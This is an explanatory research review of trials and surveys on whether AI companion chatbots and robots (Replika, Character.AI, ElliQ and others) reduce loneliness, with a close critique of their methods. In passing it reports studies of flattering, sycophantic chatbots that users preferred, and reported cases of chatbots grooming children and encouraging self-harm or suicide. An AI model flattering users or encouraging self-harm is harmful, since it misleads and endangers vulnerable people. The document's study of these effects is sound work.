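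Within the chatbot group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more at the outset tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that people who saw it that way reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the impact score ignores direction. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, someone who rated Replika as helpful as possible (7) and someone who rated it as harmful as possible (1) both get a 3. The trial also did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, so a third trait could explain both that perception and the reported impact.

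### Warm and cold versions of the same chatbot

A much larger trial, by researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot's friendliness itself benefits people (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). In one of Meta's Llama models, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings and taking an interest in the user. Adding that pattern while the model wrote made it warmer, and subtracting it made it more formal. They made five versions this way and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

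The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. For emotional health, which combined well-being, anxiety and depression, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Unlike the Replika trial, these results rule out all but very small effects.

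What the warm versions did change was how much people wanted the chatbot. All of these ratings are on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | about 11 points higher |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | about 4 points higher |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
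| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

People thus came to like the warm versions less but stayed more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over the month but were increasingly sad when the week's conversations ended. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case of this pattern. A person could fit the pattern with only slightly lower ratings for enjoyment and slightly higher ones for sadness, which is far from addiction.

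A developer who tested friendliness only in first conversations would therefore overestimate its lasting appeal.

The trial also randomized what people talked about. Those who discussed their feelings and personal problems for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect this reflects a missed benefit more than direct harm. In a separate study, people talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed their feelings every day, and worse than that of the political debaters. Because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, this comparison only hints at a missed benefit.

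Fang and colleagues' four-week trial of ChatGPT was a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The trial also randomly assigned participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they also tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavier users.

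The trial's most quoted finding is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it. Neither of these four-week trials randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so they can compare kinds of chatbot but can't show whether using one is better than not using one.

### Flattery and satisfaction with friends

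In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested one aspect of companionship, the habit of agreeing with the user. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot.

Participants given the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by people they knew, and were almost as inclined to ask it for advice. The smaller these differences were, the less satisfied they tended to be with their social lives, possibly because the chatbot had raised their expectations of other people.

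The difference of 0.19 points is small, and flattery was likely to matter in this trial because the dilemmas involved doubtful plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. It is also unclear whether the flattering chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The group without a chatbot could have settled this, but it answered only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones.

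Flattery had no detectable effect on general mood over the three weeks. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### An app that sends people to other people

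The most favorable result over several weeks comes from a trial of Flourish, the well-being app that used no manipulative tactics when users said goodbye. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait for access. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, holds short conversations and then suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk.

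Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, slightly faster among the app's users. The users' sense of belonging also rose, while the other group's stayed fairly flat. Both effects were very small, with standardized coefficients of −0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. The trial tested about 15 outcomes, and the loneliness result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04), so it needs repeating.

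The study especially needs repeating by people with no stake in the result. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. Researchers without such ties recruited the students and collected the data, which helps, but the students knew whether they had the app, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought they were supposed to.

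### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues instead tested the effect of taking AI away. In mid-2026 they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and blocked about 36 AI services in their browsers for either 14 days or one day. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, but the company had no part in designing the study or analyzing the results.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That is about one point on the 20-item UCLA scale, if scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and broader well-being didn't differ measurably between the groups at either time.

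The participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Some said that during the ban they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The trial is therefore evidence that ChatGPT displaces conversation with other people, but mostly small talk about recipes and work problems. It can't show what would happen if devoted Replika users gave it up.

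Even the small effect is uncertain. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, which could earn an $80 bonus. If the more contented members of the one-day group were the most likely to leave, the ban would seem more beneficial than it was, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for dropouts. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

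In the trial, people benefited equally from stopping, however much time they had been spending with AI each day. If heavy use makes people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had fallen out of the habit of asking other people.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
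|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Rating loneliness daily | Lower after each session, with no sign of carryover |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Journaling, or texting a student | Same as journaling, worse than a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder version of the chatbot | No discernible difference |
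| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | A waiting list | Slightly faster fall with the app |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI | Slightly higher with AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers ask the question. A person who feels 6 points less lonely at nine in the evening but is back to normal by morning will show a clear benefit in a survey taken right away, but none in a questionnaire about how often they lack companionship. Both answers are accurate. Relief for part of every evening is worth something to a person who lives alone, even if it doesn't cure their loneliness.

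The comparison group matters almost as much. In the 15-minute experiment, loneliness fell by 11.7 points more among the companion's users than among people who did nothing. But 4.9 of those points, or about 40%, arose because sitting alone with nothing to do made the second group lonelier. In the Canadian trial, loneliness fell by 2% among chatbot users, but writing a sentence a day in a journal matched that. Without the journaling group, the chatbot might have got the credit for the fall. A waiting list is also a weak comparison because it doesn't account for the effects of having a daily routine or taking part in something new.

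The rest of the difference between the trials' results may come from the products themselves, since Flourish's makers built it for well-being and Replika's makers built it for company. Flourish prompts its users to go and talk to somebody, and time with other people also reduced loneliness in the Canadian trial. But the Flourish trial also had a weaker comparison group than the Replika trial, more than twice as many participants and twice the duration, and any of these could make a small benefit easier to detect. Nobody has randomly assigned people to one product or the other.

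### Trials nobody has run

None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks. For longer periods there are only surveys, such as the one in which Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year.

The most important missing trial would run for several months and compare a companion that its developer had trained to maximize engagement with an otherwise identical one without that training. The British trial comes closest, but its researchers adjusted warmth, which is only one of the traits that engagement training might increase. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations reliably, a simple trial would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end, and perhaps twice as many at the start to allow for dropouts. A trial of that size is expensive for a university, but Chai and Meta already give different versions of their chatbots to random groups of users, so they would mainly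 have to run a test for longer and add a loneliness questionnaire.

Trials have also mostly recruited people who weren't looking for a companion, many of whom weren't very lonely. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the Canadian trial, thinks chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults, than for students surrounded by potential friends. People who already have an AI partner are harder to study, because a randomized trial would have to ask some of them to give it up, and they might refuse or grieve.

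The dispute over heavy use would be easier to settle. Researchers could pay people to talk to an AI companion for either ten minutes or an hour a day, assigned at random. If the hour-a-day group ended up lonelier or saw less of their friends, the extra time would be the cause.

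## How do people who keep using companion AI fare over months?

Character.AI users who were still chatting heavily after a year reported slightly lower well-being than similar users who chatted less or had stopped. It is unclear whether the chatbots caused this. The longest trial lasted six weeks. Evidence over longer periods comes from surveys and social media posts, and the people studied chose how much to use a chatbot.

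### A year on Character.AI

The most detailed evidence comes from two surveys of American Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues. Between September 2024 and September 2025 they surveyed 1,182 adults who had used the app for over a month, then 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured intensity of use with seven questions, including how long people chatted each day, how many characters they could confide in and how sorry they would be to lose them.

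People whose initial use was one standard deviation above average had nearly twice the odds of still using the app a year later, which would raise a typical 75% chance to about 86%. Heavier users also went on to use the characters more for companionship and to share more about themselves.

However, people who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than people who came for entertainment or other reasons. This is evidence against the idea that people looking for company are the most loyal customers, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

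Well-being was the average of six answers on a scale from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Zhang and colleagues estimated how use might be connected to well-being through two chains, multiplying the strengths of the links in each to get an indirect effect. All the numbers are in standard deviations.

| Chain | First link | Second link | Indirect effect |
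|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier use at the start → heavier use a year later → lower well-being | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Heavier use a year later → less time with people in person → lower well-being | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The results were similar, at about −0.02, for people who described their chatbots as companions and for people who disclosed more to them.

These effects are very small. The published figures for the six questions imply that one standard deviation of well-being is about 1.4 points, so 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. The average would have fallen by the same amount if one in four of the heavier users had answered one of the six questions one point lower. When the researchers left out the 108 people who had stopped using the app, the first effect doubled to −0.06, which is still small. Some people could still have been much worse off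 and others better off, even with an average effect this close to zero.

### Who dropped out

Most of the 63% who didn't answer the second survey couldn't be reached because they had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them. Those who had left made up about 60% of the original group. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 people still on the site took part.

Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey, while single people were more likely to. Single people made up 41% of respondents in the first survey and 52% in the second.

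Dropout could bias the results in either direction. The estimated harm is too large if many heavy users were thriving and left Prolific for better jobs, and too small if the heavy users who were doing worst withdrew from everything, including surveys. Zhang and colleagues used the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning and adjusted for it, but they couldn't adjust for events after that survey. The effects are only 0.02 or 0.03, so even a modest remaining bias could account for the whole result.

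Dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average includes everyone and the second includes only those who returned, who were less happy to begin with.

### Did chatbots replace time with people?

The second chain in the table is the displacement argument that people who chat more see less of others and feel worse as a result. But Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell which changed first. A man who chats for two hours a day and rarely sees anyone may have stopped seeing his friends because of the chatbot, or started chatting because his friends had moved away.

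The link between use and well-being has the same weakness, because it also relies on answers from the second survey. The researchers checked it with simulated figures for how much people had used the app between the surveys. The closer these figures were to people's use at the start, the weaker the link became. This may be because recent use matters more than last year's use, or because people who feel bad now chat more now.

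Zhao and colleagues' study of a two-week ban on AI assistants is better evidence that AI can displace human contact, but it doesn't show that using AI for companionship has this effect.

People were already talking less before these chatbots existed, so a fall in contact over time isn't necessarily due to AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings in which the number of words people spoke per day fell 28% between 2005 and 2019.

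### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* suits this question better because it surveyed people four times in a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one survey, and 979 answered all four. Their average age was 40. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, which could mean seeking company or just asking for advice about a life decision.

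The answer depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness.

| Measure | Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No |

Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that people's sense of connection is more stable than their feelings of isolation, so a subtle effect would show up in isolation first. That is plausible, but a single question is also less reliable than a longer questionnaire. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

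The researchers also asked about major events that might explain both loneliness and chatbot use, such as a move, a breakup, a new relationship or the birth of a child. People tended to feel less connected after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the link. A slower change, such as worsening depression, still could.

On average, people's social use of chatbots didn't change significantly over the year. It should have risen if loneliness and chatbot use were strongly increasing each other in most users, so any such spiral must be weak, limited to a minority, or offset by other people's declining use.

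### Which users are worst off?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who also ran the Character.AI study, published a more detailed survey of 1,131 users in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. The users were recruited the same way and probably include many of the same people. Because the survey compared users at a single moment, it can show which users are unhappy but not why.

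About 12% of participants, or roughly 133 people, named companionship as their main reason for using the app. They scored about half a point lower on the seven-point well-being scale than others who used the app just as intensively. The gap in well-being between single participants and the rest was equally large.

Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use it for companionship. The share was about 15% among those with networks one standard deviation smaller than average, compared with about 12% for those with average networks. But single users were about five percentage points less likely than those with partners to name companionship as their main reason. We would expect the opposite if a lack of partners were an important source of demand, although the sample excludes people who never tried Character.AI.

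Zhang and colleagues then tested whether intensity of use and self-disclosure made a difference. The table shows estimated well-being, in points on the seven-point scale, compared with an average user who came for something other than companionship. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Main reason for use | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By intensity of use** | | | |
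| Other reasons | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Companionship | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| **By self-disclosure** | | | |
| Other reasons | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Companionship | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

The paper found that among heavy users, people who came for companionship had lower well-being than those who came for other reasons. This gap was wider than among lighter users because the heavy users who came for other reasons were happier. People who came for companionship had about the same well-being however intensively they used the app. Some of the happier heavy users were probably enthusiasts, since the intensity questions include how proud people are to tell others about their chatbots.

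Among people who came for companionship, those who confided a lot had the lowest well-being in the table, while those who confided little did about as well as everyone else. Confiding in other people is usually associated with closeness and better well-being. Confiding in a chatbot may not work as well, or people in trouble may have more to confide. In chat histories donated by 237 users, 61% of the most personal conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

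Neither pattern was clear when the researchers identified companionship users by how participants described their chatbots, which put about half the sample in that group. The conclusion about who is worst off therefore depends mostly on the 133 people who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot.

### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get better evidence of cause and effect without running a trial. They found 3,451 people on Reddit who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The same project included the Aalto interviews with 18 users.

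They also collected posts from three comparison groups: members of forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, members of forums about voice assistants, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. They matched Replika users with people whose earlier posts showed similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, then compared how much each group changed. For example, if posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among their matches, they would attribute one percentage point of the increase to Replika.

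Expressions of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased among Replika users relative to the others. Yuan and colleagues call the effects mixed because users also wrote more about grief and other people.

The main problem is that the study treats a person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, though it may come long after their first conversation with Replika, or before it. One person in the study was losing friends, living on a fixed income and asking the forum whether Replika might help. If people join when their lives are getting worse, they may go on to write more about loneliness whether or not they use Replika. Matching them on the previous year's posts can't fully correct for a decline that has only just begun. Replika also removed erotic role-play in February 2023, early in the study, which upset many users and may have led some of them to post in the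 forums.

The study also measured loneliness indirectly, using software that looked for short sequences of words typical of forums such as r/lonely. The software might count "I was so lonely before I met her" as an expression of loneliness. People who join a forum where loneliness is a common topic may also write about it more without becoming lonelier.

### People who say it helped

In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), 90% of the students were lonely, and 30 volunteered that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

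People who found Replika useless or upsetting were likely to quit within a month, so the survey would have missed many of them. We also can't know what those 30 students would have done without it. But they described a benefit that could easily be hidden in an average well-being score.

Many of the Character.AI users also told Zhang and colleagues that their chatbots gave them emotional support, eased their loneliness or improved their mood. Others described excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from people.

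A person can benefit from a companion AI and still be lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used chatbots socially and had been with their companion for 19 months on average. People with a closer bond to their chatbot felt more cared for and connected, but they were about as lonely in general as people with a weaker bond.

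Support from a chatbot may both reduce loneliness and add to it. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese vocational students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety later, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

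### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for why people who use chatbots for company tend to be lonelier. They lead to different predictions, which existing studies have partly tested.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What studies have found |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people turn to chatbots | Loneliness comes before increased use, and stopping makes no difference | Loneliness came first on both of Folk and Dunn's measures, but people who gave up AI became slightly less lonely |
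| Chatbots displace people | Time with others falls after use increases and recovers after people stop | Time with others rose when people gave up AI, but nobody has tracked it before and after people took up a companion |
| Each makes the other worse | Both loneliness and use rise over time | Each predicted the other on one of Folk and Dunn's measures, but average use stayed flat |

The first explanation has the most support and probably accounts for most of the gap. Users who came to Character.AI for companionship scored about half a point lower on well-being than other users. The indirect effect of heavier use over a year was about 0.04 points. The two figures measure different things, but the difference in size suggests that many people were already unhappy when they started looking for company.

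That comparison could underestimate the harm. When the year-long study began, half of the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year. If the app had made them less happy during that time, the researchers would have recorded their lowered well-being as the starting point. A better study would recruit people before they first used a companion AI and ask about their friendships as well as their mood.

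Companion AI use probably has some effect of its own, at least for some people, since Folk and Dunn found that it predicted later isolation. If people stay in with a chatbot instead of visiting friends, those friends also lose company, even if they never use a companion themselves, and a survey of users doesn't measure that.

### Could companions widen social inequality?

In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, argued in Nature Human Behaviour that AI companions could help people who already have good relationships and harm those who don't. According to SmarterArticles' summary, they argue that people with friends use AI to supplement their relationships, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation, while isolated people use it as a substitute, get less practice with other people, and gradually lose social skills. The paper offers a framework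 for existing research and contains no new experiment.

The idea has a precedent in 2002 research by the psychologist Robert Kraut, who also worked on both Character.AI studies. His team reported that using the internet predicted better outcomes for outgoing people with plenty of support and worse outcomes for introverts with little, a pattern they called "rich get richer".

Some experimental evidence supports the first half of the argument. Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and had half of them prepare for it with AI. Those people were more likely to have the conversation, according to the Association for Psychological Science. This benefit requires having someone to talk to.

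The second half holds only if isolated people use companions more and the same use is worse for them. In the Character.AI survey, people with smaller networks were somewhat more likely to seek companionship and disclosed more, which supports the first point. But Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companionship use was associated with a bigger drop in well-being for people with small networks than for others, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

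*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. But the study's own estimates for intensity show the opposite. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with well-being 0.36 points higher among people with small networks and 0.14 points higher among people with large ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends, but it could equally mean that isolated users benefit more from the app.

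Two other surveys fit poorly with the inequality argument. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a similar pattern for loneliness among older people in Guangzhou. Like the Character.AI survey, both compare people at a single point in time.

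Companions could still widen inequality if they harm everyone equally and isolated people use them more. In the Character.AI data, about 15% of users with small networks and 9% of those with large networks came for companionship. Even if companionship use caused the entire 0.48-point gap in well-being, the extra six percentage points of use would lower the average for people with small networks by only 0.03 points (0.06 × 0.48). That would be about 3% of the roughly one-point difference between users with small and large networks.

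That calculation covers only current Character.AI users and would change if isolated people came to use companions much more than others. It also can't test the claim about social skills, because none of these studies measured those skills. The students' rising social anxiety is the closest evidence.

### What individual cases of severe harm can show

Small average effects don't rule out severe harm to a few people. Besides the Florida boy's death, Zhang and colleagues list reports of chatbots grooming children and encouraging eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. Some of these reports have led to lawsuits, which often end in settlements before a court tests the allegations.

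These cases don't show how often companions cause such harm. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,800 of Character.AI's 20 million monthly users would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect on anyone. A lawyer or journalist could find cases among them whether companions caused deaths, prevented them or did neither. For the same reason, the 30 students who credited Replika with ending their suicidal thoughts don't show how many lives it has saved.

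An individual case can show what a chatbot wrote to someone in danger, which a survey average can't. If a chatbot encouraged a child to harm herself, its developer has a problem to fix even if such messages are rare. To estimate how common such harm is, researchers would need to compare deaths and hospital admissions among companion users with those among similar people who don't use companions. They would also need the companies' chat records to see what was said beforehand.

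## Do companion robots and chatbots help lonely older people?

In August 2023 New York's Office for the Aging announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among older people who had lived with an ElliQ robot for at least 30 days. Small (2026) repeats the claim in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, crediting the robot with "reducing loneliness by 95%". If that figure were right, ElliQ would work far better than any chatbot in the trials of younger adults, which found either small benefits over several weeks or no benefit.

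The agency's director, Greg Olsen, said that 95% of users reported feeling less lonely, according to *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023). That figure doesn't show how much less lonely they felt. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which the chief executive of ElliQ's maker co-wrote, reports that the sample was 107 people. It gives no loneliness scores from before the robots arrived and mentions no comparison group.

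Saying that 95% of people became less lonely is different from saying that loneliness fell by 95%. Suppose 20 people all score 50 on the long UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80. After a month with a robot, 19 of them score 49 and one still scores 50. Now 95% of the group is less lonely, but the average score has fallen by only about 2%. A 95% fall in the score would take someone from 50 to 2.5, which is impossible because the scale stops at 20. Even measured from the bottom of the scale, a 95% fall would leave them at 21.5, which indicates almost no loneliness.

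### The survey behind the ElliQ figures

Broadbent and colleagues also report a larger survey of ElliQ users in 15 programs in the United States and Canada. Of 278 people approached, 173 answered, and 80% of those agreed or strongly agreed that having the robot made them feel less lonely. In *The Results Are In*, a post on the maker's blog, Andruszkiewicz (2023) reports 95.9% for what appears to be the same survey.

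| Source | People who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues | 173 | Agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot | 80% |
| Andruszkiewicz | 173 | People whose loneliness ElliQ "reduced", with no explanation of the count | 95.9% |
| New York | 107, some of them also among the 173 | People who reported a reduction in loneliness | 95% |

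The higher figures may include people who chose a milder answer. On the survey's question about quality of life, 74% said theirs was better or very much better, and including those who said "somewhat better" raises the figure to 90%.

The people who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. Of those who answered, 80% felt less lonely. With the 105 who didn't answer included, the share would be 50% if none of them felt less lonely and 87% if all of them did. Neither of these figures includes people who gave the robot back within a month.

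ElliQ also asked the questions itself, and users who had grown fond of the robot may not have wanted to tell it that it hadn't helped. An earlier survey, reported in Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (2022), has a similar weakness because its 40 participants had volunteered. None of them disagreed that the robot made them feel less alone.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows how these people would have felt without a robot. Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old from Pearl River, New York, lost her husband in November 2022 and had used ElliQ for four months when Fry interviewed her in 2023. She wondered whether she "could have made it" without the robot. Grief often eases over the first year, so she might have felt better by then anyway. Whatever ElliQ did for her loneliness, it helped when she fell one day, because it heard her call out and phoned a neighbor.

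Elizabeth Broadbent, who led the paper, said the company had mostly run the study itself and the next step was a randomized trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else" (Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*). Demaitre writes that the study had randomized controls, but the paper describes none and calls for randomized trials.

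The survey is still good evidence that many people who keep an ElliQ like it. Others were surprised or annoyed when it started conversations, and Broadbent and colleagues concluded that it best suits people who live alone and don't think of themselves as socially active. In design workshops with 28 older Swedes, participants wanted a robot that would talk readily when they were alone and mostly listen when they had company (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024), in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*).

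### A Tokyo trial with people behind the robot

The best evidence that a talking robot can relieve loneliness in older people at home comes from Japan. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 people who lived alone in or near Tokyo to spend four weeks with or without a small robot called BOCCO emo. The 68 who finished were 82 years old on average, and 94% were women.

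On the long UCLA scale, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and by 0.6 points in the other group. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. General well-being, measured on a scale from 0 to 25, improved by 1.9 points more in the robot group. The groups didn't differ detectably in depression scores or in contact with friends and relatives.

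People, not an AI, wrote the robot's side of these conversations. When a participant spoke to BOCCO emo, the robot sent the recording to an operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for it to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Relatives could also send messages through the robot from their phones. Only the reminders, quizzes and morning and evening greetings were automatic. On average, each participant had 5.5 exchanges a day.

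The trial therefore shows what people can do for a lonely person through a robot. Murayama and Takase argue that the result probably applies to automated robots too, because people who use them describe similar experiences. But participants in the trial said human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic. A 90-year-old woman said talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but talking to BOCCO felt like talking to a person.

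The Canadian students' trial gives another reason for doubt, because texting another student relieved loneliness far more than texting a chatbot did. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students with a human partner, the same as in the robot group in Tokyo. The two groups were very different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it would also make sense if loneliness fell in both because a human was replying. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same robot and having human operators reply to half of the participants and a language model reply to the other half.

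The trial probably overstates the benefit somewhat, even as a test of human-operated robots. Participants knew whether they had a robot, and those without one received nothing in its place. A weekly phone call or a daily crossword might have helped too. Staff from the company that installed the robots also handed out the questionnaires, and some participants may have answered in ways they thought would please them.

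Murayama and Takase had planned the trial assuming a difference of 7 points, the effect an earlier trial in New Zealand had found for a robotic seal called PARO. The confidence interval excludes a benefit that large. One reason may be that many participants weren't very lonely. To take part, they had to score at least 6 out of 12 on a short questionnaire, which they could do by giving the second-lowest answer to all three questions. The robot group averaged 41 on the long scale at the start, only about a third of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest.

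### Two attempts to pool the evidence

Researchers can combine small trials in a meta-analysis, which calculates an average effect and gives more weight to more precise studies. Two meta-analyses of older people published in 2026 seem to disagree.

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomized trials. Three of them, with 190 people in all, measured loneliness. The average effect was −0.67 standard deviations, which favors the devices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23.

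If scores on the long UCLA scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, that interval runs from 26 points less lonely with a device to 12 points lonelier. No loneliness treatment is likely to achieve the first, and the second would be a serious harm. Because the interval includes both, it provides almost no information about whether the devices work. Evidence of no effect would be a narrow interval around zero, like the one from −0.02 to 0.10 for social health in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots.

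The interval is so wide partly because the three trials tested very different things:

- a voice assistant that 50 older Americans used for 12 weeks
- weekly group sessions with PARO, which doesn't talk, for 118 people with mild dementia in Taiwan
- a humanoid robot that 33 British care home residents used for two weeks

Gou and colleagues estimate that 89% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the trials, rather than chance. The devices included a talking speaker and a robotic seal that doesn't talk, so even a precise average of the results wouldn't help someone choose between them.

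The interval is also wide because it is based on only three trials, too few to show reliably how much such trials vary. To allow for this, Gou and colleagues used a method that extends the interval 4.3 standard errors to each side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. (A standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is.) With the usual multiplier, the interval would have run from about −1.5 to 0.2, which still includes zero but is mostly on the side of a benefit.

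The three trials don't show that AI fails to relieve loneliness in old age. Gou and colleagues suggest several sensible reasons why it might fail, such as its inability to replace a lost husband or a lost role in the community.

The estimate for depression is more precise. Across seven trials, the devices reduced symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.48). The benefit was clearest for programs that trained memory and thinking, at 0.40. Programs that mainly offered company had an estimated effect of 0.07, with an interval from a moderate benefit to a moderate harm. Playing memory games with a robot may therefore improve mood more than chatting with it, though this comparison is based on only a few trials.

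The second analysis looks much more favorable. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies and found that loneliness improved by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). But it compared users only with themselves before they had the device, because too few studies had a usable comparison group. The narrower interval is therefore a more precise estimate of how much less lonely users became for any reason, not how much the device helped.

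This way of measuring improvement can mislead. In the Tokyo trial, the robot group improved by 0.59 standard deviations, but the group without a robot also improved, by 0.13.

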